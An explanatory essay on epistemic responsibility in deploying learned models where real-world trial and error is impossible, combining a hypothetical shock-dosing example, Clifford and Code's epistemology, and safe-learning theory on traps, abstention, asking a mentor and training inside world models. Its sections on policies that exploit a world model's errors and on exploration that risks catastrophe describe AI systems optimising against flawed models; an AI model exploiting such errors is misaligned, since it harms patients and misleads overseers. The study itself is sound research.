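# Epistemic responsibility in deploying learned models where trial and error is impossible

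## Acting without practice: the problem and its terms

Epistemic responsibility is the duty to find out and state the limits of one's knowledge before acting on other people, and to stay within those limits. Doctors and engineers have always had this duty. It now has a technical side too, because researchers are building learned models (programs whose behaviour comes from data rather than hand-written rules) for decisions that nobody can practise in the real world first.

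Many programs that choose actions learn by trial and error. In reinforcement learning, the program tries an action, receives a score and adjusts, often over millions of attempts. That works for chess, where losing a game harms no one. A program that sets drug doses has to learn from old records, or inside a simulation learned from old records, and someone must decide how far to trust it before the first patient receives a dose it chose.

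### Why practice may be impossible

The most obvious obstacle to trial and error is irreversible harm. Suppose a driverless car is waiting to turn left across traffic, and something hides part of the crossing from its cameras. The road is probably clear, but if the car accelerates and hits a pedestrian who steps out, no later correction can undo the harm. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* to argue that a less likely outcome can determine whether accelerating is defensible.

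Other experiments would be practicable but unethical. A hospital could learn a lot about a drug by giving random doses to everyone who arrived, including doses its doctors expected to fail. But experiments on patients are allowed only under strict conditions, such as genuine doubt about which treatment is better. The open-ended search of reinforcement learning does not meet these conditions, and *Medical world models in healthcare* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) calls it infeasible in medicine.

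Some events are also too rare to learn from. Dangerous moments make up a tiny share of what cars record, and the share shrinks as traffic situations grow more complex. Driving researchers call this the curse of rarity. A fleet might record months of driving with almost no examples of children running out from behind a bus.

In other cases there is no second copy of the system. If a patient with a brain tumour has surgery, nobody can observe how the same patient would have done with radiotherapy instead. Ma and colleagues note that records contain outcomes only for the actions somebody took. More time and money would ease a shortage of rare events, but would not produce a second copy of a patient. A randomised trial compares groups, so it yields an average effect and does not show what the other treatment would have done for any one person.

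### Forty patients on a high dose

A hypothetical archive holds the records of 10,000 patients in shock, a state in which blood pressure falls so low that organs begin to fail. Doctors treat shock with drugs that raise blood pressure. Of these patients, 9,960 received a standard dose, and 80% of them survived. The other 40 received a high dose, and 36 (90%) survived. Should a program trained on the archive recommend the high dose?

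The archive is offline data, meaning records of past decisions that the program cannot add to. It cannot, for example, put ten more patients on the high dose to see how they respond. It has to use the existing records to produce a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. "Give everyone the standard dose" is a policy, and so is "give the high dose when blood pressure has stayed low for an hour".

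One way to develop a policy is to use a world model, a learned model that predicts how a situation changes. Stronger forms predict how it changes as a result of an action. Fan and colleagues write the stronger form as P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), the probability of each possible next state given the current state sₜ and action aₜ. The state might hold the patient's blood pressure, heart rate and kidney function, and the action would be the dose for the next hour. The model takes the state at noon and a dose, predicts the state at one o'clock, and then uses that prediction as the starting point for two o'clock. A sequence of these imagined steps is called a rollout, and choosing or training a policy on rollouts instead of real attempts is called imagination-based learning.

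A weaker model leaves out the action and predicts only P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ). Fan and colleagues warn against reading its output as the course of the untreated disease, since the patients in the records were receiving care. Trained on the archive, it would predict how patients fare under doctors who nearly always gave the standard dose, and it could not compare doses. Adding the action makes a comparison possible, but the prediction remains an association until the modeller has dealt with confounding, the distortion that arises when something affects both the choice of treatment and the outcome. If doctors kept the high dose for younger patients, the patients' age may explain the extra survivors.

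Support means the situations and actions for which the data contain enough comparable cases. The standard dose has plenty of cases. The high dose has 40, of which perhaps two or three involve patients over eighty with failing kidneys. There are no cases at double the high dose, although a world model may still return a confident-looking rollout for it.

A short calculation shows how little 40 cases establish. Statisticians put a 95% interval around an observed proportion, using a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of every 100 repeated samples. Wilson's formula, which suits small samples, gives the interval as

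(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed survival, n the number of patients, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.9 and n = 40 this comes to 0.865 ± 0.095, or about 77% to 96%. The standard dose's 80% lies inside that range. So the high dose might save sixteen more patients in every hundred, or it might lose three. If its true survival rate were also 80%, chance alone would still produce 36 or more survivors among 40 about one time in thirteen.

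The width of that interval reflects epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and could shrink with more or better evidence. With 400 high-dose patients and the same 90% survival, the interval would narrow to about 87% to 93%, well above 80%. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the process itself. A doctor who knew that the true rate was exactly 90% still could not tell whether the next patient would survive, and more records of the same kind would not help.

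The interval covers only part of the epistemic uncertainty, because the formula assumes that the 40 patients were a fair sample of the people who might get the high dose. If doctors had picked them because they were young, adding 360 more patients picked the same way would narrow the interval but leave the estimate misleading.

### Three claims about world models

Chen and Zhu (2026), in *From Generative Engines to Actionable Simulators*, brought the phrase "epistemic responsibility" to this setting. Their January survey is mostly about robots and generated video, and their main complaint is that developers mistake realistic video for a grasp of physical cause and effect. They call medicine the "ultimate epistemic stress test" because observations are sparse and biased, interventions are irreversible and failures are often fatal. In medicine, they write, the demands on imagination-based learning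 extend beyond performance scores to epistemic responsibility. They do not define the term, so readers have to infer its meaning from three claims in different parts of the survey. A reader can accept any one of these claims without the others.

One demand is that a system must identify the limits of its knowledge before it acts. Chen and Zhu write that imagination can stand in for reality only if it is "acutely aware of its own epistemic limits". Otherwise, a policy trained on rollouts may learn to exploit the model's mistakes. If the model overestimates the benefit of the high dose, training will favour that dose because of the error. In the drug example, a system that met this demand would report the 40 cases and the interval with any recommendation.

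Even then, Ma and colleagues point out, a hazard outside the possibilities a model represents stays hidden, however well the model's stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If the archive never recorded an allergy that makes the high dose lethal, the model's uncertainty estimates won't reflect that risk, and someone has to look for what the archive left out.

Chen and Zhu also hold that learning in imagination depends less on the quantity of data and more on the structure of the model. Where nobody can collect more data, the model has to rely more on built-in constraints. For a robot these are laws of physics, while for a patient they would include survivable ranges of blood pressure and oxygen, rules for how the body handles a drug, and known directions of cause and effect.

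Constraints like these can rule out a rollout in which a patient recovers with no blood pressure. They help much less with the choice between doses, since survival of 77% and survival of 96% are both biologically possible. A constraint can also be wrong. Chen and Zhu give a tumour that shrinks without treatment as an example of an impossible rollout, but doctors have documented rare cases of this. Fan and colleagues point out that mechanistic models in general rest on assumptions that also need validating.

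The remaining claim is that people should judge a world model by the decisions it supports, not by its realism. It is the best supported of the three. Chen and Zhu report that standard scores for video realism correlate only weakly with how well a system plans or controls. They also cite WorldEval, a study in which robot policies ranked much the same when run inside a learned model as they did on real robots. By this standard, a model that draws realistic blood-pressure curves but ranks the doses wrongly is worse than a crude one that ranks them correctly.

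Ma and colleagues propose a similar test, under which a credible future matters if including it changes the ranking of actions, their admissibility or the evidence they require. The possibility that only 77% survive on the high dose matters under this test because including it puts the standard dose ahead.

Robot researchers can check a model's predictions by running the real robot, but a hospital is not free to try the high dose to see whether the model was right. The standard is therefore hardest to apply in medicine, the field that Chen and Zhu chose as their stress test. Their medical section describes a tumour simulator and a robot that hands instruments to surgeons, and it reports no patient outcomes for either.

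### The shipowner and the duty to know well

The English mathematician W. K. Clifford gave the duty its classic illustration in *The Ethics of Belief* (1877). A shipowner is about to send emigrants to sea in an old ship that has often needed repairs. He doubts that it is safe, but an overhaul would be expensive, so he talks himself out of his doubts by recalling how many voyages and storms it has survived. He watches it leave without worry and collects the insurance when it sinks. Clifford grants that the man sincerely believed the ship was sound, but holds him guilty because "he had no right to believe on such evidence as was before him".

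Clifford then changes the ending so that the ship arrives safely and makes many more voyages. He holds that the owner is exactly as guilty as before, because his guilt depends on how he came by his belief. A hospital that moved every patient to the high dose on the strength of 36 survivors would be in the same position, even if the dose later proved better. The owner did have some data from the ship's earlier voyages, but the ship was younger then, so they were weak evidence about an older ship. Machine-learning researchers call such a difference between past and present cases distribution shift.

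One reply is that only actions deserve blame, so the owner may believe what he likes if he has the ship inspected. Clifford accepts this but finds it insufficient, because a man who is already convinced cannot investigate fairly. The same worry applies to any company that tests its own model.

Clifford wrote that people often have a duty to act on probabilities, because acting and watching the results is how they get the evidence that may justify later belief. This is trial and error, which isn't available when a mistake would cause irreversible harm.

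The philosopher William James raised a different objection in "The Will to Believe," which Bivona's *On W. K. Clifford and ‘The Ethics of Belief,’ 11 April 1876* traces back to the controversy over Clifford's essay. James argued that some choices are forced, meaning that declining to choose has consequences of its own. Treating shock involves such a choice. Doctors must give some dose now, and if the high dose is better, patients will die while doctors wait for certainty. How much evidence is enough then depends on how much harm each possible mistake would do, a problem philosophers call inductive risk.

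The term "epistemic responsibility" is the title of a 1987 book by the philosopher Lorraine Code. In the second edition, Code (2020) treats "knowing well" as an obligation. Koggel (2016), in *The Epistemological and the Moral/Political in Epistemic Responsibility*, quotes the questions that Code thought philosophers of knowledge too rarely asked: "But whose claims? When? And in what circumstances?"

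Code's opponents were the reliabilists, who count a belief as justified if it comes from a process that reliably yields truths. Under her own position, responsibilism, we judge how a person went about forming the belief. Dieleman (2016), in *Responsibilism and the Analytic-Sociological Debate in Social Epistemology*, describes this as a shift from seeing the knower as a passive recorder to seeing them as an active agent.

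The dispute matters in practice when trial and error is impossible. People usually show that a process is reliable by counting its successes, but the high dose offers only 40 attempts to count. With so short a record, the case for trusting a conclusion has to rest more on how people reached it, including which doubts they followed up and which they dropped.

Sylvan (2020), in *Responsibilism within Reason*, reports that many epistemologists find responsibilism unreasonably demanding as an account of knowledge. It does seem odd to require conscientious inquiry of a child who simply sees a dog, but the objection is much weaker when the belief determines what dose a stranger receives.

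### The system and the people who answer for it

Chen and Zhu ask for the model to be aware of its limits, but Code holds that judgements of epistemic responsibility are "more appropriately assigned to persons than to faculties" such as perception and memory (quoted in Axtell's *Recent Work on Virtue Epistemology*, 1997). A learned model resembles a faculty in this respect. It can represent its limits by computing and displaying the range from 77% to 96%, but it cannot answer for the recommendation. The Blog of the APA (2023) makes the same point about automated decisions in general, arguing that people can challenge a human decision-maker's reasoning and hold that person responsible, while blaming a computer does no good.

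*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) treats advanced AI models as emerging participants in inquiry, which must themselves be epistemically trustworthy. That is a reasonable goal for designers, but meeting it would not give the patient's family anyone to question.

The arrangements around a model can supply such a person. *Beyond Epistemia* (2026) compares a clinician who uses a generative model on its own with one who uses the same model inside a larger system. That system retrieves passages from an accredited guideline, sets them apart from the model's own text and displays conflicts between sources. The clinician must verify and countersign every assertion before it enters the medical record. Only the second arrangement assigns responsibility at identifiable points.

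Countersigning can become automatic, especially when the model is usually right. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that even a correct answer can do harm if it trains people to accept fluent output in place of warranted belief. Clifford had the same fear, and thought a society was worse off losing the habit of testing its beliefs than holding some false ones. A doctor who countersigns the high dose without looking at the number 40 makes the shipowner's mistake, whether or not the patient lives.

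## What can be learned when one mistake may be final

A doctor can refuse to countersign a dose based on 40 cases, but somebody still has to find out whether the dose works. Most mathematical guarantees about learning programs do not help answer that question, because they assume the program can recover from every error it makes.

### Regret, traps and optimism

Researchers judge a learning program by its regret, the gap between the reward it collects and the reward the best policy would have collected in the same environment. Some regret is inevitable because the program has to learn what works. The usual goal is sublinear regret, meaning that total regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, so the average per step shrinks towards zero. A program that falls one point short of the best policy on 1,000 of its first million steps, and matches it on the rest, has an average regret of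 0.001.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses a two-action example to show how this goal can become unreachable. The program earns one point per step as long as it takes action a. If it ever takes action b, it enters a trap, a state where it earns nothing from then on whatever it does, and its regret grows in proportion to time. In a mirror-image environment, a is the fatal action and b the harmless one. The program cannot tell which environment it is in before it acts, so every learning rule fails in at least one of them.

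Theorists usually avoid the problem by assuming that there are no traps, or by dividing time into episodes and returning the program to its starting point after each one. A hospital looks like the episodic case because another patient arrives after each death. Under the episodic assumption, that arrival would count as a fresh start, and the program could cause as many deaths as it needed to learn.

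Many algorithms explore through optimism. They assume an untried action is as good as the evidence allows, try it, and drop it if the result is poor. This works when later gains can make up for early losses, which is impossible when the loss is a death. Suppose 20 actions are untried and each has an independent 5% chance of being fatal. A learner that tries all 20 has a 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, chance of surviving. If each trial instead involves a different patient, the program can continue after a death, but on average one of the 20 patients dies.

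More sophisticated exploration does not remove the danger. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) studied programs guaranteed to approach the best possible performance in any computable environment. Such a program has to keep testing possibilities, since any of them might lead to a better policy. As a result, unless the environment offers near-perfect reward forever, every event, including the program's own destruction, either happens eventually or becomes permanently impossible for the program to bring about. Cohen and colleagues call a program that can no longer destroy itself incapacitated, because a capable machine would have to lose most of its powers to reach that state.

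Their definition of optimal performance compares the program with the best policy from its current state so, oddly, a program in a trap counts as optimal because no policy could do better there.

### Answering only when sure

A program that must not experiment should at least recognise when it lacks an answer. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, turned this requirement into a formal definition, known as KWIK. The learner starts with a set of hypotheses, one of which is true. In each round it receives a case, possibly chosen to be as awkward as possible, and either predicts the outcome or outputs "I don't know". It has to meet two conditions:

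- Every prediction must be within a tolerance ε of the truth. A single worse prediction makes the whole run a failure, and the probability of a failed run must be at most δ.
- The number of "I don't know" outputs must stay within a bound that depends on ε, δ and the set of hypotheses. After each one, the learner observes the outcome.

Without the bound, a learner could meet the accuracy condition by never answering.

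Li and colleagues give the example of a bar where one patron, the instigator, starts a fight whenever present unless a second patron, the peacemaker, is there too. A learner must predict fights for the owner without knowing who is who. With three patrons, Ann, Ben and Cal, there are six possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker. Ann and Ben come in on the first night. Some of the six pairs imply a fight and others do not, so the learner outputs "I don't know". A fight then breaks out, which leaves only two pairs, because the instigator must be Ann or Ben and the peacemaker must be Cal.

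If all three come the next night, both remaining pairs imply peace, so the learner can predict it with certainty even though it still can't tell who starts the fights. If Ann then comes alone, the two pairs lead to different predictions, and the learner has to abstain once more before it can identify everyone. Each "I don't know" eliminates at least one of the six hypotheses, so the learner can abstain at most five times.

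Medical outcomes involve chance, which makes certainty much more expensive. To estimate an unknown probability to within ε, the KWIK learner of Li and colleagues needs

(1/2ε²) × ln(2/δ)

observations. For the survival rate on the high dose, with a tolerance of 5 percentage points and a 5% chance of failure, that is 738 patients. The archive's 40 patients support a tolerance of only about 21 points. This is wider than the interval from Wilson's formula, which is an approximation, because the KWIK bound has to hold whatever the true rate is.

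The learner also gets its 738 observations by outputting "I don't know" and then observing the outcome. But in a hospital, nobody can observe the outcome of the high dose unless a doctor gives it.

Even when outcomes involve no chance, a learner that must never be wrong can take a very long time to learn. Suppose a disease occurs with exactly one combination of n yes-or-no findings. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) explains that, in the worst case, a KWIK learner needs 2ⁿ − 1 examples before it is sure of the answer. With 20 findings, that is over a million. A learner allowed to make mistakes could predict "no disease" every time and be wrong once. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) treats KWIK as the extreme case in which the penalty is infinite for an error and finite for an abstention, and mentions a relaxed version that permits a fixed number of errors.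 Whether one missed diagnosis is acceptable is a medical question rather than a mathematical one.

KWIK also depends on the truth being among the hypotheses. If it is not, they may all agree on a wrong prediction.

Li and colleagues designed the framework to make exploration efficient. In their route-finding example, the learner provisionally assumes that a road of unknown cost is free, so that it will try that road. The same signal of ignorance can protect people only if it leads to a different response, such as a question or a refusal.

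### Asking a mentor

A program can learn about many of the actions to avoid from an experienced person, without trying them. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied a program that may ask such a mentor what to do. They use "catastrophe" for any irreparable harm. The chance of getting through a whole run without catastrophe is the product of the chances of avoiding it on each step, so a 99.9% chance on each step leaves only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps. The program's total extra risk compared with the mentor's therefore has to approach zero as runs get longer, which a falling average risk per step does not guarantee.

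The program should also become self-sufficient, meaning that the number of questions it asks grows more slowly than the number of steps. Plaut and colleagues proved that these goals conflict in general. In the worst case, a program that limits its questions in this way is almost certain to cause a catastrophe over a long run, even if the mentor could certainly avoid one. Their proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, where knowing the right action in one section doesn't help the program find the right action in another. The program cannot ask about every section, so it has to guess in most of them, and the small risks accumulate.

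The goals become compatible if the mentor's policy belongs to a family of rules that is simple enough to learn. One such family is "give the high dose when blood pressure is below some cut-off", where the program only has to find the cut-off.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to programs that must earn reward as well as avoid catastrophe. The program begins with no experience of its environment, never returns to the start and may never meet the same situation twice. It does not observe its rewards. When it asks for help, the mentor shows it the action they would take. Regret here is the difference between the program's total reward and the mentor's when both start from the same state and each chooses its own actions, so a program that falls into a trap adds to its regret on every later step.

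The result depends on an assumption called local generalization, which is that advice about one situation carries over to similar ones. If μ(s, a) is the probability of avoiding catastrophe when taking action a in situation s, and m(s) is the mentor's action there, the assumption is

|μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′))| ≤ L × distance(s, s′)

Using the advice for s′ in situation s changes the risk by at most a constant L times the distance between s and s′. For example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably carry similar cancer risks if they are otherwise alike.

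The program holds a set of candidate policies, each with a weight, and repeats these steps:

1. It observes the situation and proposes an action, with more heavily weighted policies having more influence.
2. Among the stored situations in which the mentor chose that same action, it finds the nearest one.
3. If even that one is further away than a threshold, the program asks the mentor, takes the mentor's action and stores the case.
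4. Otherwise it takes the action it proposed.
5. At random moments it also asks in order to check its candidates, and reduces the weight of those that disagree with the mentor.

Suppose the program proposes the high dose for an 84-year-old with failing kidneys, but the most similar patient for whom the mentor chose that dose was 45 and had healthy kidneys. The program then queries the mentor. Thousands of similar patients on the standard dose would not change this, because they provide no evidence about the high dose.

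The random checks keep mistakes few, while the distance threshold keeps each mistake small. With T steps and situations described by n numbers, the program makes roughly T^(1/(2n+2)) mistakes, each adding at most L × T^(−1/(n+1)) to the risk. The total extra risk is the product of these, L × T^(−1/(2n+2)), which shrinks as T grows. One catastrophe can spoil at most the whole run, so multiplying by T gives a limit on lost reward. Regret and the number of questions both grow roughly as

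T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

which is slower than T. This leaves out constants, logarithms and factors for how hard the mentor's policy is to learn and how widely the situations vary.

For a million steps and n = 1, the formula gives about 32,000 questions, or one step in 31. With n = 10 it gives about 534,000, and with n = 20 about 720,000. Describing a patient in intensive care takes more than 20 numbers, so the system would be very slow to become self-sufficient. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting from existing records could reduce the questions significantly, but their theorem does not cover this. They also say the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

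### Abstaining when there is nobody to ask

As more systems are deployed, it may become impractical to give each one a supervisor. Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, therefore studied a program that works alone but can decline to act. It already has a policy that works in familiar cases. In each round it sees a new case and either follows the policy or abstains. Abstaining earns zero, while acting earns at most 1 and can lose any amount. The program sees the result only when it acts, so abstaining doesn't show it what acting would have done. This is a bandit problem, meaning that a program chooses among options and sees only the result of its choice.

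The model measures unfamiliarity as distance from one fully familiar case, where acting is known to be beneficial. The reward for acting can change by at most L per unit of distance. Standard bandit algorithms begin by trying every option once. Liaw and Plaut proved that this first trial alone can produce infinite expected regret if very distant cases are common enough.

Caution does not always make learning possible. Suppose a run has 1,000 rounds, every case is at distance 1,000, and L = 1. In one possible world acting always earns 1, and in another it always earns −999. Both worlds fit everything the program knows about the familiar case. If they are equally likely, acting even once gives an expected regret of at least 499.5, while never acting gives 500. With ten times as many rounds and cases ten times as far away, both figures rise about tenfold, so the regret per round does not fall.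 The program cannot learn here because every case is far from what it knows and it can get evidence only by taking the risk.

When cases come from a fixed distribution, Liaw and Plaut's algorithm achieves sublinear regret. It draws a trusted region around the familiar case, with a radius equal to the logarithm of the number of rounds (about 14 for a million), and always abstains outside it. It divides the region into small cells and tracks the average result in each. It acts in a cell until the average, plus allowances for error and for variation within the cell, falls below zero.

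Inside the trusted region, the algorithm is still optimistic, because it acts in an untested cell until the results show harm. Each loss is small compared with a long run because rewards can change only so fast. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that errors in their model are irreparable only for a run of a given length, since a long enough run would make up for any of them. That may be acceptable for money or wear on a machine, but treating more patients does not bring back one who has died.

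### Whether the assumptions hold at the bedside

The guarantees for programs with a mentor measure regret relative to that mentor, so low regret does not imply good results. Suppose the mentor is a doctor who gives every shock patient the standard dose, and 80% survive. A program that copies this doctor perfectly has zero regret. If the high dose would save 90%, ten patients in every hundred die unnecessarily, and the program gets no evidence of this because it never gives the high dose.

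Kosoy's approach can improve on the mentor, but it requires a stronger assumption. The mentor must never take an action that leads into a trap, and must have at least a small probability of taking the best action in every state. The program can then approach the best policy even if the mentor rarely follows it. The doctors in the archive gave the high dose to 0.4% of patients, which might be enough if they sometimes gave it to every kind of patient. They never gave double the high dose, so if that were best for some patients, the assumption would fail. Kosoy's proof also requires a finite list of hypotheses about the environment and the mentor.

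A real mentor has to be reachable and answer before the patient gets worse, whereas in these models the answer arrives at once. The models of Plaut and colleagues also give the mentor a single fixed policy, although two doctors may choose different doses for the same patient. In their 2024 paper, they suggest that it may be better to avoid an application if it has no mentor who is almost always safe.

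Measuring similarity is harder still. The 2025 algorithm needs exact distances, which Plaut and colleagues compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar cases. Nobody has built one. The choice of measurements also matters. If cancer risk jumped sharply at 3 mm, the two X-ray spots would differ greatly in risk despite being close in size. Similarly, if two shock patients match on age, blood pressure and kidney function but only one is allergic to the drug, the distance between them is zero when nobody has recorded the allergy.

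Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, describe a program that hands control to a mentor without using a distance measure. The program receives rewards between 0 and 1, but its initial beliefs allow for rewards as low as −L. A long run of good rewards makes such a loss look unlikely in familiar conditions. When something happens for the first time, past rewards don't rule out a permanent loss, so the program's predicted reward falls. If it falls below a fixed threshold, the mentor takes over. With L = 999, a 1 in 500 chance of permanent loss is enough for this to happen.

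Ebtekar and Cohen define novelty by the length of the shortest computer program that can pick out the present moment from the history so far. They proved that if L is large enough, their agent never causes a simply describable event before a mentor has. Its regret against the best mentor is also sublinear. But no computer can run the agent exactly, and it avoids harmless novelties along with dangerous ones.

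Liaw and Plaut's model doesn't require a mentor, but they assume that abstaining is always safe. A program that recommends films can skip a recommendation with little harm. But treating shock is a forced choice in William James's sense, and a surgical robot can't safely stop halfway through an operation.

One remedy is to let "abstain" mean "give the standard treatment", which for shock would be the standard dose. The reward for abstaining is still not guaranteed to be zero, since one patient in five died on that dose, and the archive may hold very few patients like the one who needs treatment now.

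## Training inside a learned model

When the archive holds few patients like the one who needs treatment now, a program can use a world model to try the high dose on thousands of simulated patients without harming anyone. But the model was trained on the same 10,000 records, so its simulated patients may respond in ways that real patients would not.

### The training loop

Richard Sutton set out the basic idea in 1991 in *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting*. A Dyna program builds a model of what its actions do and uses the model to improve its decisions. Sutton already described such models as "ofttimes incorrect". Modern versions repeat five steps:

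1. Encode. The program compresses the observations, such as monitor readings, laboratory results and past doses, into a compact state.
2. Learn transitions and rewards. It adjusts the world model until the predicted next states and rewards match the records. For a shock patient, the reward might be one point for each hour alive.
3. Generate rollouts. Each one starts from a recorded state and runs for a set number of steps, with the policy picking the actions and the model predicting rewards as well as states.
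4. Improve the policy. Training makes actions that led to high imagined reward more likely.
5. Act. The program uses the new policy in the real world, adds the results to its records and starts again.

For the first three steps, Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, introduced a design called the recurrent state-space model. It has four parts, in which ~ means "drawn at random from":

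- Memory: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)
- Transition model: sₜ ~ p(sₜ | hₜ)
- Observation model: oₜ ~ p(oₜ | hₜ, sₜ)
- Reward model: rₜ ~ p(rₜ | hₜ, sₜ)

The memory h follows a fixed rule, so it can carry forward information such as a patient having received antibiotics six hours ago. The random part s allows for the possibility that the patient responds to them and the possibility that they don't. A model with only the fixed part would predict a single future, and a program searching for good actions could easily exploit its inaccuracies. If the model has only the random part, it tends to lose information over many steps.

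During training, an encoder q(sₜ | hₜ, oₜ) estimates the state using the current observation, while the transition model predicts it without that observation. Training reduces the difference between the two and also teaches the model to reconstruct the recorded observations. A rollout has no observations, so the transition model alone predicts each state from the one before. It does this without generating images or monitor readings, which saves enough computation to make thousands of rollouts practical.

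The 2018 system, PlaNet, had no trained policy. At every step it compared many sequences of actions inside the model, took the first action of the most promising plan, and planned again. *Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) introduced Dreamer, which replaced this search with a policy trained on rollouts. Dreamer also had a value model, which estimated the reward still to come after a rollout ended. On 20 simulated control tasks, Dreamer averaged 823 points after 5 million steps of real interaction, against 332 for PlaNet. The best program without a world model needed 100 million steps to reach 786.

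### When no real attempt corrects the model

Using the policy in the real world exposes the model's mistakes. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that the high dose saves 95% of patients over eighty. Those patients start getting it, more of them die than the model predicted, and the next round of training lowers the estimate. With offline data, the loop stops after the fourth step, so nobody discovers the error until a hospital uses the policy.

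Researchers have tried both versions of the loop in the video game Minecraft. Finding a diamond takes an experienced player about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes the third Dreamer, the first program to find diamonds from scratch without human data, but it practised in the real game for up to 100 million steps. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) gave its successor, Dreamer 4, only 2,541 hours of recorded human play.

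Dreamer 4 first trained a world model to predict the recordings. It then learned to imitate the players and predict rewards, and finally improved its policy on rollouts from the world model. Two precautions limited the damage from model errors. Training penalised the policy for moving far from a frozen copy of the imitation policy. The world model also learned from an even sample of the recordings, because extra examples of success would have made its predictions too optimistic. A medical model trained on records with too many survivors would be too optimistic for the same reason.

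In 1,000 hour-long test games, Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe 29% of the time, compared with 11% for a general vision-language model further trained only to imitate the players. Dreamer 4 found diamonds in about seven games (0.7%) and was the first program to do so after learning only from recordings.

The world model also needed few examples of actions. When Hafner and colleagues supplied the key presses for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, the model achieved at least 85% of the gain in accuracy that the full set provided. Learning from so few examples would be useful for rare treatments, but the result may not carry over to them. A key press does much the same thing throughout the game, while a drug may act quite differently in a patient with failing kidneys.

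Robot systems from November 2026 also train a policy inside a fixed model. *DexWAC* (2026) improves a robot hand's policy inside a frozen world model, using short rollouts that each start from a real observation. *Accelerated Reinforcement Learning for Soft Robotics* (2026) also holds its model fixed while the policy trains. Other developers feed results from the policy back to the model. World-VLA-Loop, a system covered in the survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), returns the updated policy's rollouts to the model because a fixed simulator fails most often in states that only a changed policy visits.

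A model that retrains only on its own predictions gets no new evidence to correct its errors. Chen and Zhu warn that this loop can amplify bias. If one group of patients received worse care in the past, the model may predict worse outcomes for them and then reinforce that prediction, even though nothing in their physiology explains the difference.

### How far a small error can reach

The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, bounds the error in a model's estimate of a policy's value. Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ. With a discount factor γ of 0.98, the largest possible total is 1 + 0.98 + 0.98² + … = 1/(1 − 0.98) = 50.

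Let V(s) be the true expected total from state s under some policy, and V̂(s) the model's figure for the same policy. Assume that the model has the rewards right, but at each step puts up to a share ε of the probability on the wrong next states. The derivation takes four steps:

1. Each value equals the current reward plus γ times the average value of the next state. The current rewards cancel, so any gap comes from what happens next.
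2. Some of the gap comes from the wrong probabilities. Every state is worth between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so misplacing a share ε changes the average by at most ε/(1 − γ).
3. The rest comes from the model's errors about how much the next states are worth. If D is the largest gap at any state, this part is at most D.
4. Together these give D ≤ γ(ε/(1 − γ) + D), and solving for D gives

D ≤ γε/(1 − γ)²

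With γ = 0.98 and ε = 0.01, the limit is 0.98 × 0.01 ÷ 0.0004 = 24.5. A model that is 99% right at every step could therefore be wrong by almost half of the 50-point scale.

That limit is too pessimistic. It lets the model misplace a fresh 1% of the probability at every step for ever, which would add up to more than all of it after 100 steps. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, tracked the share that stays correct instead, which is at least 0.99ᵗ after t steps. They proved that the error is at most

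1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε))

which here is 50 − 33.6 = 16.4. No tighter limit is possible in general, because a simple example reaches it. Suppose a patient earns one point for each hour alive and 1% of patients die every hour, but the model predicts that nobody dies. The true value is 33.6 and the model's figure is 50. After two days, all the simulated patients are alive and 38% of the real ones are dead.

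The limit doubles when a program chooses the policy that looks best in the model. The model may undervalue the best policy by 16.4 points and overvalue the chosen one by as much, so the chosen policy could be up to 32.8 points worse than the best one.

A low average error on the records does not rule this out. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version of the lemma that averages the error over the situations the policy visits inside the model. Suppose a model of the shock archive is perfect for the standard dose but misplaces 25% of the probability for the high dose. Its average error over the archive is only 0.1%, because 40 of the 10,000 patients received the high dose. But a policy that always gives the high dose meets the 25% error at every decision.

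The lemma also assumes that the error per step never exceeds ε, but in practice it often grows during a rollout. Each prediction becomes the input for the next, so small mistakes accumulate, a problem called compounding error. If a model predicts blood pressure 2 points too high each hour, the simulated patient's pressure may be 24 points above the real patient's after 12 hours. The recorded data may not contain that combination of readings, in which case the model's next prediction is little more than a guess. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes rollouts that leave the recorded data in this way and end in physically impossible behaviour. Other rollouts drift back to states like those in the data but are still wrong, as Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues found in *Biased Dreams* (2026).

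### Why optimisation finds the errors

Training favours the actions whose value the model overestimates. If the policy encountered the model's errors at random, overestimates and underestimates might roughly cancel out.

The same thing happens without a world model. Suppose a hospital compares 20 treatments, each with a true survival rate of 80%, using records of 64 patients per treatment. Each estimate then has a standard error of 5 percentage points, which is the typical size of its chance error. The highest of 20 independent estimates will on average be about 1.87 standard errors too high, so the best-looking treatment will appear to save about 89% of patients. The exaggeration comes from picking the highest estimate, even though each estimate was calculated correctly.

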